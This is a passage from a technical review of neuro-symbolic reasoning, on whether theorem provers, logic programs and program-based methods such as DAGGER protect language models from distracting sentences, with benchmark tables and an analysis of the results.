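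Marconato and colleagues report that, in experiments, BEARS estimates uncertainty better than other standard methods. It also helps people decide what to label, since labels are most useful for concepts on which the networks in the ensemble disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several networks can learn the same shortcut. NeSyDM, a later method, replaces the ensemble with one network that fills in the concepts step by step. Marconato and colleagues report that its uncertainty estimates are at least as good, without the need to choose an ensemble size.

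### Letting a pretrained model name the concepts

All these methods train g on the task's own answers, which causes the ambiguity. The position paper *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* favours prompting a pretrained model instead. Such a model already associates the shape of a 6 with the number, and it keeps that association because it isn't trained on the four sums. Marconato and colleagues add that pretraining may work like two of the other remedies, because matching huge numbers of pictures with captions resembles concept labelling and also involves many tasks at once.

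The benefit depends on using the model's own names for concepts. The CLIP classifier in rsbench was also pretrained, but it was then trained on the answers, and its concept score on EvenOdd was only 0.04. That score is noisy, but it gives no reason to expect pretrained features alone to prevent shortcuts.

A prompted model can also misread its input. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which pretrained models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. They also describe "symbol hallucinations", which occur when a language model has to invent both the concepts and the program that uses them. The concepts can then have little to do with the input, even though the program's answers are mostly right. Giving the model a fixed list of concepts and a fixed program makes this less likely, but someone still has to check its readings against a few labelled pictures. In the four sums, one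 labelled picture of any digit would expose a wrong t.

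## Does an external solver make a language model harder to distract?

When the input is text, a pretrained language model can translate the problem into formulas or a short program, and a separate solver, such as a theorem prover or a Python interpreter, then computes the answer. In the notation r(g(x)), the language model is g and the solver is r. There is a good logical reason to expect this arrangement to help with distractors, but it applies only when the translation is correct.

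### Why extra premises should do no harm

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a valid conclusion. If the premises P prove the conclusion C, then they still prove it after we add any premise d:

if P ⊢ C, then P, d ⊢ C.

Adding premises doesn't invalidate a proof, because a proof is a finite list of steps, each of which uses only certain premises or earlier steps. Suppose the premises are that every dog is an animal and that Rex is a dog. The proof that Rex is an animal stays the same if we add that every rose is a plant, or a thousand such facts. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because extra tokens dilute it. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) start from this property of proofs in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and require a reasoner's answer to stay the same when irrelevant sentences are added to the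 premises.

Because of monotonicity, adding premises cannot change an answer of "true" or "false", but it can change "unknown", the answer when the premises prove neither the conclusion nor its opposite. For example, if Rex is a dog and the question is whether he is friendly, adding the rule that all dogs are friendly changes the answer from "unknown" to "true". That rule is not a distractor, because it changes the correct answer. If the translation is correct, adding any number of distractors leaves the answer unchanged.

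Everything then depends on the translation. Suppose the solution needs k sentences and the model translates each of them correctly with probability q. Suppose also that each of m distractors has a probability h of turning into a formula that spoils the answer. If these events are independent, the accuracy is

q^k · (1 − h)^m.

With k = 4, q = 0.98 and h = 0, this is 92% for any number of distractors. With h = 0.01 and 20 distractors, it falls to 75%. A solver therefore makes correctly translated distractors harmless, but even rare harmful mistranslations can add up when there are many distractors.

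### How a distractor can still spoil the answer

The simplest failure occurs when the prover cannot parse a formula. If the prover rejects the whole input because of one malformed line, a badly formalized distractor makes the correct formulas useless too.

A readable but wrong formula can do more damage. Suppose the distractor is "Rex's owner is not a dog person" and the model translates it as "Rex is not a dog". This contradicts the premise "Rex is a dog", and in classical logic contradictory premises prove everything. For example, "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is a dog or a fish", which together with "Rex is not a dog" implies "Rex is a fish". Because classical logic is monotonic, the prover can still prove that Rex is an animal, but it can now also prove that Rex is not an animal.

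The language model may also translate the wrong sentences. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives an example from a system for syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) in several languages. While rewriting the problem in a standard form, the model picked a distractor as a premise, so the formal problem was wrong before any reasoning began.

Some solvers are not monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can remove a conclusion. Answer set programming, for example, is a form of logic programming that can draw conclusions from the absence of information. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* uses it with a rule of inertia, by which a condition continues to hold unless some event ends it. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the kitchen, the program concludes that the football is in the kitchen, because it cannot prove that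 she dropped it. If we add the fact that she dropped it on the way, the program correctly removes the conclusion. But if Mary only almost dropped the football in the story and the language model translates this as "dropped", the program loses a correct conclusion.

Ordinary programs aren't monotonic either. If one line of Python sets the number of apples to 7 and a later line that encodes a distractor sets the same variable to 4, the 4 overwrites the 7.

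### New nouns instead of new facts

LINC, a system from 2023, asks a language model to translate a problem into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" things. The theorem prover Prover9 then decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested LINC on 81 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary English. Each problem also had a second version, in which another team had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones without changing the answer. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, in per cent, and the change on the reworded ones, in percentage points.

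| Language model | Direct answer | Change | Chain of thought | Change | LINC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85.2 | −40.7 | 87.7 | −25.9 | 60.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | −38.3 | 92.6 | −19.8 | 60.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 | −18.5 | 87.7 | −1.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 | −17.3 | 92.6 | −2.5 | 69.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 | −11.1 | 88.9 | +1.2 | 70.4 | +3.7 |

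These changes are calculated from the accuracies in the paper because several of the differences it lists do not match them. For example, the paper lists a fall of 29.63 points for Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers, but the accuracies, 86.42% and 48.15%, differ by 38.27 points. The corrections do not alter the overall pattern.

LINC never lost more than four of the 81 answers, while direct answering lost up to 33. But chain of thought was more accurate than LINC on the reworded problems with all five models.

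This experiment doesn't test the monotonicity argument, because the reworded problems contain no extra facts. LINC is stable here for a different reason, which is that each step of a proof still works if we rename every "dog" in the premises and conclusion as "teapot". When the model answers directly, its errors look more like reliance on a spurious correlation between how plausible a conclusion sounds and whether it is true.

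LINC's low accuracy comes mainly from translation errors. Bansal and colleagues also ran it on all 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, translating each problem ten times and taking a majority vote. Prover9 could not run 341 of the 2,040 translations, often because a bracket was missing or a relation had two arguments in one formula and one in another. Other translations ran but left out an obvious link. If one premise mentions "Dog" and another "CuteDog", the prover cannot connect them without a rule that cute dogs are dogs, so it returns "uncertain". *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) also found that language models translate well on artificial problems with clear templates but poorly on FOLIO.

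Having the model explain each sentence before translating it raised LINC's accuracy on the full set by 1 to 10 points, but chain of thought remained more accurate with every model.

Formal notation without a solver gives less protection. When Bansal and colleagues had the models write the formulas and then answer without a solver, accuracy fell by 5 to 22 points on the reworded problems. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), which does add irrelevant statements, asks language models to build proofs from statements in OWL, a formal language for describing categories. As the ratio of relevant to irrelevant statements went from 1:1 to 1:20, three measures of proof quality fell by between 42% and 53%. Giving the models plain language instead of formal notation changed performance by less than 8%.

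### Irrelevant sentences in front of a theorem prover

LINC has not been tested with distracting sentences, but Hoppe and colleagues tested a similar system. They took 520 yes-or-no questions from a logic benchmark and put one, two or four irrelevant sentences in front of each. The added sentences were facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms such as "True is not false". Seven language models answered directly, with chain of thought, or by translating the text for a theorem prover.

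On the original questions, the three methods did about equally well on average. When irrelevant sentences were added, direct answers and chain of thought stayed between 73% and 74%, while the version with the prover lost between 4 and 11 points. The monotonicity argument seems to imply the opposite. With GPT-4o-mini, the prover version fell from 84% to 73% when the added sentences were logical statements, whereas chain of thought scored 81% on the same questions.

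Most of the damage seems to come from syntax. When the prover could not read a translation, Hoppe and colleagues recorded a random guess, so if a share e of the translations is readable and a share a of those gives the right answer,

accuracy = e·a + (1 − e)/2.

Suppose a, the prover's accuracy on readable translations, stays at 90%. If e, the share of translations that are readable, falls from 85% to 58%, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 73%. In the experiment, every kind of added sentence made unreadable translations more common. The three weakest models produced readable translations for between 4% and 37% of the questions. Among readable translations, the prover was more accurate than the other methods for most kinds of distractor. That supports the argument for monotonicity, although the questions with readable translations may have been easier.

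The effect on accuracy depended on the kind of distracting sentence. Unexpectedly, Wikipedia facts did little harm, although they are the hardest to express in logic. Hoppe and colleagues think the models left them out. The models did try to translate the logical statements, and accuracy fell further with each one added. When translating truisms, they often invented symbols for "true" and "false" that the prover did not recognise. One truism lowered accuracy, but adding more had no further effect.

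Two features of the test make the other methods look good. The prompts warned the models about irrelevant details and included worked examples with distractors, which Shi and colleagues had found to help across prompting methods. The right answer was also "no" for 340 of the 520 questions, so always answering "no" would score 65%, only modestly below the average of 73%. The sentences came from unrelated sources, so the test gives little evidence about connected distractors.

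Sending error messages back to the model reduced the number of translations the solver couldn't parse but didn't consistently raise accuracy, probably because the corrected formulas could be parsed but were wrong. Translating each sentence separately may work better, since a distractor that can't be parsed could then be dropped without losing the rest. Monotonicity makes dropping it fairly safe, because removing a premise can lose a proof but can't create a false one.

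Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, translate one sentence at a time and retry unreadable translations instead of dropping them. Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, writes each formula in LaTeX, which is common in its training data, and a simple program converts it to Prover9's notation. When the model wrote Prover9's notation directly, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors and accuracy was 10 points lower.

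Kartáč and colleagues had the system judge whether 500 syllogisms were valid, then mixed in three to five premises from other syllogisms on related topics. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.2% with the prover, and from 84.2% to 83.4% without it. The version with the prover lost more accuracy, but it was still almost 8 points more accurate when there were distractors. Its advantage comes from the prover itself, because when Qwen3 judged the formulas instead, accuracy on the original syllogisms was only 79.2%.

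The prover may have lost some points for correct answers. Kartáč and colleagues describe no check on whether the premises they added changed an argument's validity. For example, it is invalid to argue that all roses are flowers and some flowers are red, so some roses are red. Adding the premise "all roses are red" would make the argument valid, because the system follows Aristotle in assuming that roses exist, but a correct answer of "valid" would be marked wrong. On the official test, the system scored 95.3% without extra premises and 97.4% with them, though each set had only about 190 arguments.

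The prover can also find the distractors. Kartáč and colleagues had it remove each premise in turn and check whether the conclusion still followed. A premise was counted as relevant if the conclusion no longer followed without it. This gave an F1 score of 88 out of 100 for identifying relevant premises, compared with 73 when the language model chose them from the formulas.

### Family stories with answer set programming

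*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* describes an earlier system, from 2023, that takes the same approach. GPT-3 turned each story into simple facts, such as who is whose mother, and an answer set program applied handwritten rules to them. One of its tests was CLUTRR, the family stories with supporting, irrelevant or disconnected facts. On a corrected version of the data, with 100 stories of each kind, the system scored 97% without distractors, 84% with supporting facts, 92% with irrelevant facts and 90% with disconnected ones.

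Of the 37 wrong answers, 16 came from remaining errors in the data, 21 from GPT-3's translations, and none from the solver. In one story, Watt and Celestine ask their mother whether they can play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one child as the other's mother. On a simpler version of CLUTRR, where the sentences are easier to translate, the system scored 100% with every kind of distractor.

The same paper tested the system on StepGame, which describes the relative positions of objects and adds statements about irrelevant ones. In 1,000 stories that needed one to ten reasoning steps, the system's answer differed from the dataset's 108 times, and a manual check found that the dataset was wrong in 107 of those cases. So when translation is nearly perfect, the solver gives almost complete protection against distracting statements, even though answer set programming doesn't guarantee this in general.

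### Programs for arithmetic problems

For arithmetic, the usual external solver is a Python interpreter. *PAL* (2022) introduced program-aided language models, which write a short program instead of calculating in words. This removes arithmetic errors, but the model still chooses which numbers to use. The model also depends on wording that the interpreter ignores. On two of *PAL*'s tasks, replacing meaningful variable names with random characters and removing the comments made the method less accurate than chain of thought. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier work in which running code helped when a problem's numbers changed, but the models still had trouble interpreting the problem.

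Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested programs on arithmetic problems with distractors. Their benchmark, DistractMath-BN, contains 3,685 problems in Bangla, which they made from two existing sets, MGSM and MSVAMP. Each problem has about 2.7 distractors, and they fall into three types:

- a quantity that belongs to someone or something else, such as a sister's lollipops
- an irrelevant property of something in the problem, such as how long a walk took
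- an event with no effect, such as a purchase that someone planned but did not make.

GPT-4.1 and one native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same.

GPT-4.1 did worse on problems with distractors when it wrote programs than when it used chain of thought. It scored 56.0% with programs and 64.9% with chain of thought on MGSM, and 49.6% and 63.2% on MSVAMP. About 5% of the programs failed to run, but programs would still have scored lower if all of those had given the right answer. Al Nazi and colleagues did not report GPT-4.1's scores on the original Bangla problems, so some of the gap may not be due to distractors.

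### A graph that marks the distractors

DAGGER, a method proposed by Al Nazi and colleagues, has the model write a graph instead of a program. Each node contains a number or an operation, such as subtraction, along with the names of the nodes it uses. The model must also mark whether each node is a distractor.

In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and puts the rest into bags of 2. The distractors are a shop selling another 50, a sister who has 18, and a friend who eats 3 a day. With chain of thought, Gemma 3 12B added the shop's and the sister's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48 bags. The trained DAGGER model gave each distractor its own node, marked it as a distractor, and used only the other nodes to calculate (30 − 2) / 2 = 14.

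A simple program then computes the result. It starts from the final node and works backward through its dependencies, so it never reaches an unused number. The published procedure does not use the distractor marks, so if the model marks the sister's 18 as a distractor but still includes it in the sum, the program will add it. The marks can therefore help only by changing what the model writes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the robustness drop in points for two sizes of Gemma 3. "Untrained" means the model received only instructions and examples of the graph format in its prompt.

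| Model and method | MGSM, original | MGSM, distractors | Drop | MSVAMP, original | MSVAMP, distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, chain of thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 23.6 |
| 12B, graph, untrained | 60.4 | 47.7 | 12.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 13.1 |
| 12B, graph, trained | 78.4 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 12.0 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 54.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 60.7 | 28.8 | 31.9 |
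| 4B, graph, untrained | 24.8 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 57.2 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| 4B, graph, trained | 54.8 | 31.4 | 23.4 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 27.4 |

In the 12B model, the graph format alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the accuracy drop caused by distractors. Without any training, it cut the drop by about 10 points on both MSVAMP and MGSM. On MSVAMP, accuracy with distractors rose by 12 points. On MGSM, however, the untrained graph format was less accurate than chain of thought even with distractors, because it scored 16 points lower on the original problems.

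Training in two stages mostly reversed that loss. The model first learned from 3,000 graphs written by GPT-4.1 that produced the right answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for graphs that were valid, ran and gave the right result. The two stages together raised the 12B model's accuracy on MGSM by 18 points on the original problems and 16 points on those with distractors, so the drop in accuracy caused by distractors hardly changed.

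The example graphs were essential for robustness to distractors. With reinforcement learning alone, the 12B model gained 7 points on the original MGSM problems but less than 1 point on those with distractors, so the gap between the two grew to 19 points.

Model size matters as much as format. The trained 4B model's drops of 23.4 and 27.4 points are no smaller than those of the 12B model with ordinary chain of thought. The graph still helps the smaller model somewhat. On MGSM, the trained graph and chain of thought both score 54.8% on the original problems, but the graph scores 5 points higher with distractors. The untrained 4B model lost 60% of its accuracy on MGSM, more than the 52% that chain of thought lost. Its drop was only 14.9 points because it started at 24.8%.

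Al Nazi and colleagues measured the effect of the distractor marks in models that had completed only the first training stage. On MSVAMP, removing the marks from the training graphs raised the 12B model's accuracy drop from 11.4 to 15.8 points and the 4B model's from 22.6 to 25.4. Accuracy on the original problems barely changed. With chain of thought, the 12B model's drop was 23.6 points, so the marks account for 4.4 points of the improvement and the rest of the graph method for 7.8.

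Even the format's effect may not come entirely from structure. Asking the model to mark distractors also tells it that some numbers may be irrelevant, much like the instruction that helped in Shi and colleagues' tests. A fairer comparison would use a chain-of-thought prompt that asks the model to label every number as relevant or irrelevant.

GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% with the graph format on the MGSM problems with distractors, 4 points above chain of thought. Prompt wording can make that much difference. On the original English problems, the model's chain-of-thought score ranged from 78.4% to 89.6% depending on the prompt, and the graph format's 89.2% falls within that range.

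### Does the table support the abstract's claim?

The abstract claims "comparable aggregate accuracy across original and distractor-augmented splits", with 89% fewer tokens than reasoning models. The claim holds if it means that the trained model's average accuracy over all the problems is close to a reasoning model's. The trained 12B model averages 69.4%, and Qwen 3 8B, the best reasoning model in the study, averages 71.4%. But the table contradicts the claim if it means that distractors barely affect the trained model, since even the 12B version loses 12 to 14 points.

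| | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B, trained graph |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, original | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| MGSM, distractors | 70.5% | 64.0% |
| MSVAMP, original | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| MSVAMP, distractors | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| Average tokens per problem | 3,128 | 359 |

Qwen is clearly better than the graph model on MGSM, and the two are equal on MSVAMP with distractors. The graph model's scores drop slightly less when distractors are added, but they also start lower. Its relative drops are 18% and 15%, compared with 20% and 18% for Qwen, so the two are about equally robust.

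The larger difference is in computation. The graph model writes 89% fewer tokens, as claimed in the abstract, though each token takes more computation because the model has 12 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the graph model needs about one sixth as much in total. On MGSM, distractors increased Qwen's output from about 2,070 to 3,660 tokens, while the graph model's output rose from 411 to 519.

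The abstract also claims that the robustness appears without training on problems with added distractors. That is accurate, although the training graphs contained an average of 0.21 distractors that were already in the problems. The untrained 12B model is better evidence for the claim, because its drop was already small.

Some of the errors on this benchmark may reflect unclear problems. In one, Pancho walks 20 miles a day, but a later statement reads, in Al Nazi and colleagues' translation, "Except for weekends, he walks 10 miles." The expected answer of 120 miles a week is correct only if the reverse is true, with 20 miles on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day. Qwen used up its limit of 7,168 tokens without answering. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this partly to the distractors about walking times, but most of the reasoning they print is about the contradiction between the two statements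 about distance.
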